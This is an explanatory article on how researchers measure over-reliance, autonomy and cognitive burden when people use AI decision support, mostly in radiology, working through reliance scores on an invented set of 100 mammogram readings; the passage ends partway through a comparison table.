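# Measuring User Autonomy, Cognitive Burden and Over-Reliance in AI Decision Support

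## What are reliance, autonomy and cognitive burden?

AI decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The recommendation may be a diagnosis, a score for the risk that a defendant will flee if released on bail, or advice from a chatbot. Developers can test the software alone by comparing its answers with the correct ones, but this doesn't show how people will use it. People ignore good advice, follow bad advice, and sometimes stop examining the case. Researchers therefore also measure over-reliance (following advice that the person should have rejected), autonomy (whether the person still makes the decision) and cognitive burden, also called cognitive load (how much mental effort the work takes).

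Reading a mammogram with an AI system involves reliance, autonomy and cognitive burden. A radiologist gives each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Categories 1 and 2 mean the image looks benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The category is not a diagnosis, but it helps doctors decide what to do next, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all ten training images but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

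Suppose one of those 12 images shows harmless tissue, the screen suggests a 4, and the radiologist enters a 4. This is over-reliance if the radiologist would otherwise have entered a 2. Autonomy concerns whether the radiologist weighed the suggestion against the image or accepted it without checking. Cognitive burden concerns whether the suggestion saved effort or added another opinion to reconcile with the image. The category in the patient's file doesn't show which of these things happened.

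### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the observable act of using AI advice in a decision, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Trust comes early in that sequence and reliance comes last, so many other factors can intervene. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance. A radiologist with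 an hour left to read sixty images may be in that position. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people decided.

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on the case. Over-reliance means following advice that the person should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that they should have followed. The main difficulty is deciding what the person should have done. Many researchers judge this by the outcome, so if the advice was wrong, the person should have rejected it. But someone who accepts a wrong suggestion may have decided sensibly if the system is nearly always right and the case had no visible warning sign.

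Researchers want users to show appropriate reliance, which means telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. High accuracy does not show that a user is doing this. A radiologist who accepts every suggestion from a system that is right 19 times in 20 will also be right 19 times in 20, without ever telling a good suggestion from a bad one.

### Automation bias and where the idea came from

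The vocabulary predates current AI and comes from research on autopilots, control rooms and alarms. Parasuraman and Riley established much of it in a 1997 paper, which called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect or under-use of it "disuse". As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is the operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers who automate a job without regard for how people will then perform in it, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do. This term is useful because a count of users' errors does not show how much of the fault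 lies with the users and how much with the people who arranged their work.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence. The term comes from psychologists, including Skitka, who worked with NASA in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes the two errors that the bias produces. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to detect it. For example, a radiologist may pass over a small tumour because the software didn't mark it. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information, like the radiologist who enters a 4 for harmless tissue because the screen suggests a 4.

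Skitka's set-up shows how a researcher can provoke both. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail, whereas the other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave instructions that the instruments contradicted on six others.

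People miss gauge readings even without automation, so omissions are evidence against the automation only if students with the aid miss more of the same six events than students without it. Commission errors can't be compared this way, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow. A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked, noticed the conflict and sided with the computer. The button press is the same in both cases. To find out which explanation was right, Skitka ran further experiments in which the automated and ordinary information were equally prominent.

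After testing pilots in simulated flights in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias by its cause, as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a shortcut, or "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Later authors have used the term more loosely. Dratsch and colleagues mean by it a propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls it a tendency to over-rely on such systems and calls the opposite tendency algorithmic aversion. Under the looser definitions, a pattern of following wrong advice is enough to show automation bias, whatever the person was thinking. The stricter definition requires evidence of what the person looked at, which a list of final decisions does not contain.

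### Autonomy and cognitive load

A person decides autonomously when the decision comes from their own values and competent judgement. Definitions in the literature put more emphasis on freedom. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022), for example, describes autonomy as the ability to act independently and to make free decisions about oneself, in line with one's values and without coercion or outside pressure. This definition suits a patient choosing a treatment, but it suits a radiologist less well, because radiologists make decisions about other people and can lose autonomy without being coerced if they stop examining the images themselves. A definition that covers professional decisions therefore has to include competence.

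A person can delegate a decision to a machine without losing autonomy. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, requires such delegation to be explicit, intended and generally not secret. A hospital that lets software clear the easiest images under a written policy meets that requirement. A radiologist who, over some months, comes to accept whatever the software suggests has also delegated decisions, but without anyone choosing this. The radiologist's perceived autonomy, the feeling of deciding for oneself, may not change.

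Cognitive load is the mental demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that working memory holds about four chunks of information, which limits how many competing diagnoses a doctor can weigh under time pressure. AI advice can reduce this load by narrowing the range of diagnoses to consider, but it can also add to it because the doctor has to assess the advice as well as the patient.

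Reliance, autonomy and cognitive burden can vary separately, so one measurement cannot serve for all three. A radiologist can copy every AI suggestion and still feel entirely free, because they are able and allowed to override it. Feelings of competence can also mislead. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) raises the possibility that AI support increases these feelings in the moment while undermining long-term mastery. It also presents the hypothesis that a system that argues for a single option pushes the user into a passive role.

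Low load is also ambiguous. Readers may report less effort because the software took over tedious work or because they no longer check it, and an effort questionnaire can't distinguish the two. Load also affects checking directly. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey link complacency, or monitoring automation too little, to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A tool that frees ten minutes may therefore improve checking, or worsen it if a manager fills that time with more cases.

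Reliance, autonomy and cognitive burden do not always improve together. A doctor who compares every suggestion with the image has a higher cognitive burden but may rely on the system more appropriately as a result. A doctor who weighs the evidence carefully but still follows a wrong suggestion has exercised judgement, though an outcome-based score will count the case as over-reliance. A doctor who must justify every override in writing may keep deciding well but feel controlled.

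### Over-reliance and dependence

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which happens in a single decision, from dependence, a pattern over time in which a person comes to substitute the system for their own judgement and learning. It argues that either can occur without the other. A tired radiologist who accepts one wrong category from the system has over-relied on it without being dependent. A colleague who has used an excellent system for years may hardly ever follow wrong advice, because the system rarely gives any, but may still have lost the ability to read an image without it.

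Measuring over-reliance and dependence requires different observations. To detect over-reliance, a researcher needs a case with a known right answer and a record of what the person did with the advice. A one-afternoon study cannot detect dependence, because the researcher has to follow people for some time to see how they perform without the tool, or whether they are willing to work without it at all.

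Losing a skill is not always harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that few people need to worry that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic, since calculators are reliable and replace one narrow skill at low stakes. They see large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as different because the models are not yet reliably correct across the range of things people use them for, and because the skills at risk include critical reasoning and judgement. The first reason weakens as models improve, but the second holds up better because people need those same skills to notice when the advice is wrong.

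### One-step and two-step designs

How much a study can reveal about reliance depends heavily on when the advice appears. In a one-step design, the person sees the case and the AI's advice together and gives one answer. In a two-step design, the person decides alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Who Goes First?*. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's estimates from the start. The other group recorded provisional findings, clicked a button to reveal the estimates, and could then revise.

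Psychologists call this two-step arrangement the judge-advisor system. The person is the judge and, in these studies, the AI is the advisor. In a typical trial, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of an individual, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that individual, and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with a plain-language explanation, and the participant has to pick out the features the AI highlighted, which shows whether they read the explanation. The participant then predicts again and gives a new confidence rating.

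For each case, the researcher now has a first answer, the advice and a final answer. When the first answer and the advice differ, the researcher can see whether the person switched and whether switching helped or hurt. A one-step study records only the advice and the final answer, so when those match, the researcher cannot tell whether the person adopted the advice or had reached the same conclusion unaided. This is true of wrong answers as well as right ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. If a study collects only one answer per case, that rule cannot distinguish a trainee who was misled by the suggestion from one who would have made the same mistake alone. A researcher can partly fix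 a one-step study by having the participants, or a comparable group, decide similar cases without AI. This gives an estimate of how often the advice changed answers overall, but does not show which answers changed.

Researchers usually prefer a two-step design, which Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Four experiments used a one-step design, some of them alongside the two-step one. But asking for a first answer changes the situation under study. Fogliato and colleagues list reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including sunk costs and the habit of looking for confirmation of what they already believe, and argue that reopening a finished analysis tends to take extra effort. People who have committed to an answer may therefore resist advice they would have accepted beforehand. They could also accept advice more readily, if they give a careless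 first answer because they know that help is coming.

Two-step studies are also bad at detecting errors of omission, in which a radiologist skips part of an image because the software flagged nothing there. In these studies, the radiologist has already searched the image before seeing the software's output. Many workplaces also show the advice at once, because that is simpler and can save time, so the design that measures reliance most clearly often doesn't match the conditions in which people rely on AI at work.

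## How is over-reliance calculated from people's decisions?

Most reliance scores are fractions calculated from three things recorded in a two-step study: the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. The scores differ in which cases they count and what they divide by, so the same set of decisions can give one person an over-reliance score of 80%, 60% or 20%.

In an invented example, a radiologist looks at 100 mammograms and decides whether each patient needs further tests, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer. At first, the radiologist and the AI are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 20, and only the radiologist is right in 10. The radiologist's first decisions are therefore right 70% of the time, and the AI's answers 80%.

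The radiologist and the AI disagree in 30 cases. The radiologist switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 where the AI is right and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong, and never changes an answer when the two agree. The final decision is therefore correct in 60 + 12 + 4 = 76 cases, or 76%.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest score is the agreement rate:

Agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions = 88 ÷ 100 = 88%

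In 70 of those 88 cases the radiologist had given the AI's answer before seeing it. Someone who ignored the AI completely would still score 70%, so a high agreement rate may only mean that the person and the AI tend to reach the same answers. The switch rate avoids this problem by leaving out the cases where they agreed from the start:

Switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements = 18 ÷ 30 = 60%

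The 60% switch rate doesn't show whether switching helped. If all 18 switches had been to right answers, final accuracy would have been 88%. If 10 of the 18 had been to wrong answers, it would have been 68%, lower than the radiologist's accuracy without the AI.

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

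Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the radiologist settles on 30%. The radiologist has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.25. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) write the formula with absolute values in *Under what influence*, a paper on how far AI changes clinicians' decisions, so their score doesn't show the direction of the move. A radiologist who dropped to 10% after seeing the advice would also score 0.25, whereas the signed version gives −0.25. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their review, which would turn the 0.25 into 4. The score is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. With yes-or-no decisions it can only be 0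 or 1, and its average is the switch rate. It also shares the switch rate's main weakness, which is that the formula doesn't include the right answer.

### Eight combinations and three ways to label them

To account for the correct answer, researchers mark the first decision, the advice and the final decision as right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three "views" on how to label these combinations. The table applies all three to the radiologist's 100 cases.

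| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
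| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

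The traditional view ignores the first decision. Anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, and anyone who ends up rejecting its right answer has under-relied:

Over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%

Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

The 80% over-reliance score counts 16 cases, but in 10 of them the radiologist had already made the same mistake alone. The AI misled the radiologist in only the other six. There is still some reason to count the 10, because a second opinion that agrees can stop a person from looking again, but we can't tell from the traditional score whether that happened.

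Researchers still split results by whether the AI was right, partly because this doesn't require asking people for a decision before they see its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it had no explanation and 37.7% of the time when it had one, a difference that could be due to chance. They followed about 60% of the wrong advice, though some may have made the same mistake without it.

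The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, labels all eight combinations by whether the outcome was good or bad. Its vocabulary is confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a person who was initially wrong accepted correct advice, which is not over-reliance in ordinary usage.

The dominance view has the advantage of keeping combinations that the appropriateness view drops, such as when a person is right, sees the AI agree, and then changes to a wrong answer. Campagner and colleagues found this among the less confident participants in a study of spinal X-rays, where it helped make changes for the worse more common than changes for the better. They suggest that people who doubt themselves may start to doubt an AI that agrees with them. The study had only seven participants, so its results are weak evidence.

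### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who argued that it matters ethically whether the AI talked someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. They therefore count only cases where the first decision and the advice differ in correctness. When the person and the AI agree from the start, an observer can't tell whom the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. The remaining cases yield two scores, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

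RAIR = switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

RSR = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

Over-reliance in this sense is 100% minus RSR, and under-reliance is 100% minus RAIR. Here, over-reliance is 60% and under-reliance is 40%. The two scores should be read together, because a person who accepts all of the AI's advice has a RAIR of 100% but an RSR of zero, while a person who ignores all of it has a RAIR of zero and an RSR of 100%.

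The two scores are most informative when converted to switch rates. The radiologist switched in 60% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 60% of those where it was wrong, and so showed no ability to tell good advice from bad within the disagreements. Accuracy still rose from 70% to 76% because the AI was right in two-thirds of the disagreements, so even indiscriminate switching corrected more errors than it introduced.

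The same comparison changes how we should read Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using a two-step design. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it, while RSR was 72% without it and 69% with it.

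Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 72% as a sign that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice. But these people switched in about 30% of the cases where the AI was right and about 28% of the cases where it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was good or bad. With highlighting, the rates were 39% and 31%, which suggests that people distinguished right from wrong advice only slightly.

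Schemmer and colleagues also argued that the highlighting did not simply make people more compliant, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. The evidence for this is weak, because their figures are uncertain enough that RSR could have fallen by about ten points. Each participant's RAIR and RSR were also calculated from only about four reviews each, since the first answers were right a little over half the time and both scores came from the same 16 reviews.

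Small denominators are a general problem with these scores. The radiologist's RSR depends on only 10 of the 100 cases, so one different decision would move it by ten percentage points. The scores are also hard to compare between people of different skill. An expert's RAIR covers only cases the expert first got wrong, which tend to be harder than the ones a beginner gets wrong. If the expert has the lower RAIR, the reason may be stubbornness or harder cases.

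Schemmer and colleagues say that people show appropriate reliance when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, a result known as complementary performance. They set no minimum RAIR or RSR. The radiologist fails this test, because 76% accuracy with the AI is higher than the radiologist's 70% alone but lower than the AI's 80%. To beat the AI, a person has to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. The radiologist rejected wrong advice four times and right advice eight times, and so finished four points below the AI. With the same RSR, the radiologist would have needed to accept at least 17 of the 20 pieces of right advice, a RAIR of 85%, to beat the AI.

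### Scores for studies without a first decision

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) introduces scores for one-step studies that compare how often a person follows the AI with how often the AI is right. If the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who follows 88 recommendations must have followed at least eight wrong ones. In these scores, any excess over the AI's accuracy counts as over-reliance and any shortfall as under-reliance.

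The radiologist followed 16 wrong recommendations, but the excess is only eight points because the radiologist also rejected eight right ones, and the two kinds of error partly cancel out. In the extreme case, a person could follow all 20 wrong recommendations, reject 20 right ones and show no over-reliance on this measure, with a final accuracy of only 60%.

The 100 cases give four different figures for over-reliance. One is the number of harmful switches divided by the number of all initial disagreements, following the formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review.

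| What counts as over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice, whatever the first decision (traditional view) | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Giving up a right answer, out of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong (100% − RSR) | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Giving up a right answer, out of all initial disagreements (Raees and Papangelis) | 6 ÷ 30 | 20% |
| Following more recommendations than the AI gets right (Schoeffer and colleagues) | 88% − 80% | 8 points |

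None of these is a miscalculation, but a reader can't compare two published over-reliance figures without checking what each study divided by.

Because an excess or shortfall says little about which advice people followed, Schoeffer and colleagues add a score for the quality of reliance, Q. It places the final accuracy within the range that was possible at that agreement rate. The radiologist rejected 12 recommendations. If all 12 had been right, final accuracy would have been 68%, and if all 12 had been wrong, it would have been 92%. The actual 76% lies a third of the way up:

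Q = (76 − 68) ÷ (92 − 68) = 0.33

When people follow more recommendations than the AI gets right, Q is the share of their rejections that were justified, which here is 4 out of 12, or 0.33. Someone who rejected advice at random would get 0.20, because 20% of the advice was wrong. By this score the radiologist does better than chance, even though RAIR and RSR showed no discrimination. This is because the radiologist's own first reading differed from the AI's answer in half of the cases where the AI was wrong, but in only a quarter of those where it was right. Q reflects this independent skill, whereas RAIR and RSR measure only what the radiologist did after a disagreement.

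The Q score that people would get by rejecting advice at random depends on the AI's accuracy, even though the formula adjusts for the possible range. It is 0.20 for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 0.40 for one that is right 60% of the time, as long as people follow more advice than the AI gets right. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend Q for comparing studies because they say it does not depend on the AI's accuracy, but researchers should compare Q with its chance level before using it this way. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed, Q was 0.29 with one kind of explanation and 0.22 with another. Random rejection would have scored about 0.33, so participants did slightly worse than chance at choosing which advice to reject.

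Their argument that accuracy alone is not enough is more persuasive. They imagine people who follow half of the advice of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and who are right 50% of the time themselves. One explanation makes them more selective, so that they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them follow 90% of the advice, including all of the wrong advice. Final accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so the two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

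A person can be more accurate than the AI through luck rather than good judgement, especially in a small study. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets seven of ten cases right, and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations, chosen at random, the person has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

### Measuring influence

Campagner and colleagues argue that researchers should measure influence, meaning how far the AI's output changes a person's decision or their confidence in it. They applied a set of measures to four medical studies, in which clinicians read knee MRI scans, heart traces (ECGs), spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the participants they list for the four studies add up to 314, including 274 in the endoscopy study. In all four studies, the clinicians made a decision before seeing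 the AI's answer.

Agreement can be misleading. Final decisions matched the AI's advice 71% of the time in the MRI study and 72% in the X-ray study, but clinicians switched to the AI's answer after only 3% of recommendations in the MRI study, compared with 19% in the X-ray study. The switching percentages are out of all recommendations, including those the clinician already agreed with, so the radiologist in the example would score 18% rather than 60%. The MRI readers agreed with the AI mainly because they had reached the same answers themselves.

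Their influence index captures this difference by comparing agreement before and after the advice:

Influence index = chance-corrected agreement of final decisions with the AI − chance-corrected agreement of first decisions with the AI

The correction is needed because two people answering yes or no at random agree about half the time. If yes and no are equally common in the radiologist's cases, agreement of 70% becomes 0.40 after correction and 88% becomes 0.76, so the index is 0.36. The index was 0.27 in the X-ray study, 0.18 for ECGs, 0.13 for endoscopy and zero for MRI. A high value is not necessarily good, because switching to a wrong answer raises the index as much as switching to a right one.

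Two further measures separate the harm of following wrong advice from the harm of rejecting right advice. The automation bias score divides the odds that the AI misleads a person by the odds that the person correctly resists wrong advice. For the radiologist, this is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (4 ÷ 96), or about 1.5. The self-anchoring score divides the odds that the person wrongly rejects right advice by the odds that the person accepts it and corrects a mistake. The radiologist's score is (8 ÷ 92) ÷ (12 ÷ 88), or about 0.6. On either measure, a score above 1 means the error is more common than the correct response.

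In the MRI study, automation bias was 0.02 and self-anchoring was 6.94. The AI almost never misled the radiologists, but they did not use most of the help it could have given. They would have scored very well in an evaluation that measured only over-reliance.

Under Campagner and colleagues' formula, the automation bias score equals 1 when RSR is 50% and grows without limit as RSR approaches zero, although they say it equals 1 when RSR is zero. They prefer the score to RSR because it uses all the cases and should therefore be more precise, but the gain is small. The radiologist's score still depends almost entirely on the ten cases where only the radiologist was right at first, and the other 90 add very little information about how the radiologist handles wrong advice.

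One measure of appropriate reliance combines people's decisions and confidence into a single score. It counts every case in which the person corrected a mistake or resisted wrong advice. If the person and the AI were both right from the start, the case counts only if the person became more confident. If both stayed wrong, it counts only if the person became less confident. The average score across the four studies was 0.51, and the MRI study had the lowest at 0.28. After a correction for chance, only the ECG study scored above zero.

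These low scores are hard to interpret. A radiologist who is certain of a right answer, and just as certain after the AI agrees, earns no credit despite doing nothing wrong. In the example, the score would be 16% if the radiologist's confidence never changed in the cases of agreement, and 86% if it always moved in the desired direction. The decisions and their accuracy are the same in both cases, so most of the score reflects how people fill in a confidence scale.

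### What published studies use, and whom they test

Studies vary widely in the scores they use. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Eight reported the agreement rate, eight the switch rate and only one the weight of advice. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these simpler scores are probably more common in the wider literature than in these 22 experiments.

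Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, mostly people recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Both choices affect what the scores mean. Novices often guess, and a lucky guess counts as a correct first decision. If the person then switches to the AI's wrong answer, RSR counts this as abandoning a correct judgement, even though the first answer was only a guess. This was probably common in the hotel-review experiment, where unaided accuracy was about 55% on a task with two possible answers.

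A simulated AI can cause a different problem, because the researchers choose which cases it gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can learn to spot systematic errors, such as a tool regularly failing on one kind of image, but cannot spot errors that follow no pattern. If the researchers choose those cases at random, a low RSR may show only that participants had no way to spot the mistakes.

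The formulas also work best for yes-or-no questions. On the five-category scale for mammograms, a radiologist could choose 2 and the AI 4 when the right answer is 3. If the radiologist switches from 2 to 4, the change counts towards the switch rate but not towards RAIR or RSR, because both answers are wrong. Drafted text is even harder to score, because a person may accept one sentence, rewrite another and delete a third.

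The usual scores also don't reflect how harmful an error is, so a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up each count as one wrong decision. Schoeffer and colleagues show how to give more weight to following wrong advice than to rejecting right advice. This doesn't quite solve the problem, because following wrong advice can lead to either a missed cancer or an unnecessary follow-up.

### What the first decision changes

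RAIR, RSR and the influence measures all use two-step designs, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Having committed to an answer, they may resist the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues and found that people who decided first followed the AI less often and were less accurate than people who saw its advice immediately. An RSR measured in a two-step study may therefore make people look more resistant to wrong advice than they would be at work.

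Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first decision instead, using a model built from the answers of people who worked without AI. Like any comparison with unaided people, this would not show which answers the AI changed.

Even a perfect record of first decisions wouldn't establish what the person should have done. Suppose the radiologist knows that the AI is right 80% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong. Accepting every recommendation would raise accuracy from 76% to 80%, but it would also reduce RSR to zero and raise traditional over-reliance to 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this contradiction by comparing people's decisions with those a rational decision-maker would have made with the same information.

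## Was following the AI a reasonable choice at the time?

Scores based on hindsight can count a reasonable decision to follow an AI as over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an unsure person who is right 60% of the time and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time but turns out to be wrong in this case.

Their other example is two loan applications that are identical in every detail and receive the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart.

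Fok and Weld propose judging the person's strategy instead of the outcome. Reliance is then appropriate if the person accepts advice when the AI is more likely than they are to be right, and rejects it otherwise. This comparison depends on what the person knows. If they know only the AI's overall record, the best they can do is always follow whichever is usually better, the AI or their own judgment. If they also recognise the kinds of case the AI gets wrong, they can reject its advice in those cases. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.

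### Splitting the shortfall in two

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a calculation in *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also published as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare the person with an ideal user who has the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, and always follows whichever is more likely to be right.

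In the example of the 100 mammograms, the radiologist and the AI disagree on 30. Suppose a radiologist can tell by looking which of these 30 are familiar cases and which are unusual, perhaps with scars from earlier surgery. The AI is right in 16 of the 18 familiar cases, and the radiologist in the other two. In the 12 unusual cases, the AI is right in four and the radiologist in eight. The calculation then has five steps.

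1. **Reliance level.** This is the same as the switch rate, which is 60% for the radiologist.
2. **Rational baseline.** This is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI (80% accuracy) or never following it (70%). The baseline is 80%.
3. **Rational benchmark.** The ideal user follows the AI in the 18 familiar cases and rejects it in the 12 unusual ones. Together with the 60 cases where both were right from the start, this gives 60 + 16 + 8 = 84%. Combining the radiologist's judgement with the AI's could therefore gain four points over the baseline.
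4. **Best score at the person's own reliance level.** The radiologist followed the AI in 18 disagreements. The best 18 to choose would have been the familiar ones, so this score is also 84%.
5. **The two losses.** The radiologist actually scored 76%. Guo and colleagues divide each part of the shortfall by the possible gain:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at own reliance level) ÷ possible gain = (84 − 84) ÷ 4 = 0

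Discrimination loss = (best score at own reliance level − actual score) ÷ possible gain = (84 − 76) ÷ 4 = 2

The radiologist followed the AI as often as the ideal user, but in the wrong cases. For instance, they may have followed it in 11 familiar cases and seven unusual ones. The whole eight-point shortfall is discrimination loss, twice what the combination could have gained.

Telling this radiologist to rely less on the AI would be bad advice. If they followed it in only nine disagreements, and chose them just as indiscriminately, accuracy would fall from 76% to 73%. They need to get better at recognising the unusual cases. Rejecting the AI in the seven unusual cases where they had followed it, and following it in the seven familiar cases where they had rejected it, would raise accuracy to 84%.

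Other users can have the opposite problem. The table compares the radiologist with the ideal user, a user who always follows the AI, and a cautious user who follows it in only nine of the familiar cases, eight of them correctly. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy, and the last column is the over-reliance score based on relative self-reliance (RSR).

| User | Follows the AI in | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Over-reliance (100% − RSR) |
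|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 11 familiar, 7 unusual | 76% | 0 | 8 | 60% |
| Ideal user | 18 familiar | 84% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Always follows | 18 familiar, 12 unusual | 80% | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Cautious user | 9 familiar | 77% | 7 | 0 | 10% |

Even the ideal user has an over-reliance score of 20%, because the AI was wrong in two of the familiar cases. The cautious user has a lower over-reliance score but is seven points less accurate.

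Guo and colleagues measure the loss in accuracy, or in whatever else the decision is judged by, because relying on the AI too much or too little can be harmless. If the person and the AI were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, always following the AI would give the same expected result as never following it. Dividing the loss by the possible gain is less helpful when that gain is small. If the possible gain were one point instead of four, an eight-point loss would give a score of 8 instead of 2, which sounds far worse for the same number of mistakes.

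### What could the person have recognised?

The split depends heavily on what the researcher assumes the person could tell apart. Every row of this table describes the same 100 decisions by the radiologist.

| What separates the 30 disagreements | Benchmark | Best at 60% reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the radiologist can see | 80% | 76% | 4 | 0 |
| Familiar or unusual | 84% | 84% | 0 | 8 |
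| A visible sign of who is right in every case | 90% | 88% | 2 | 12 |

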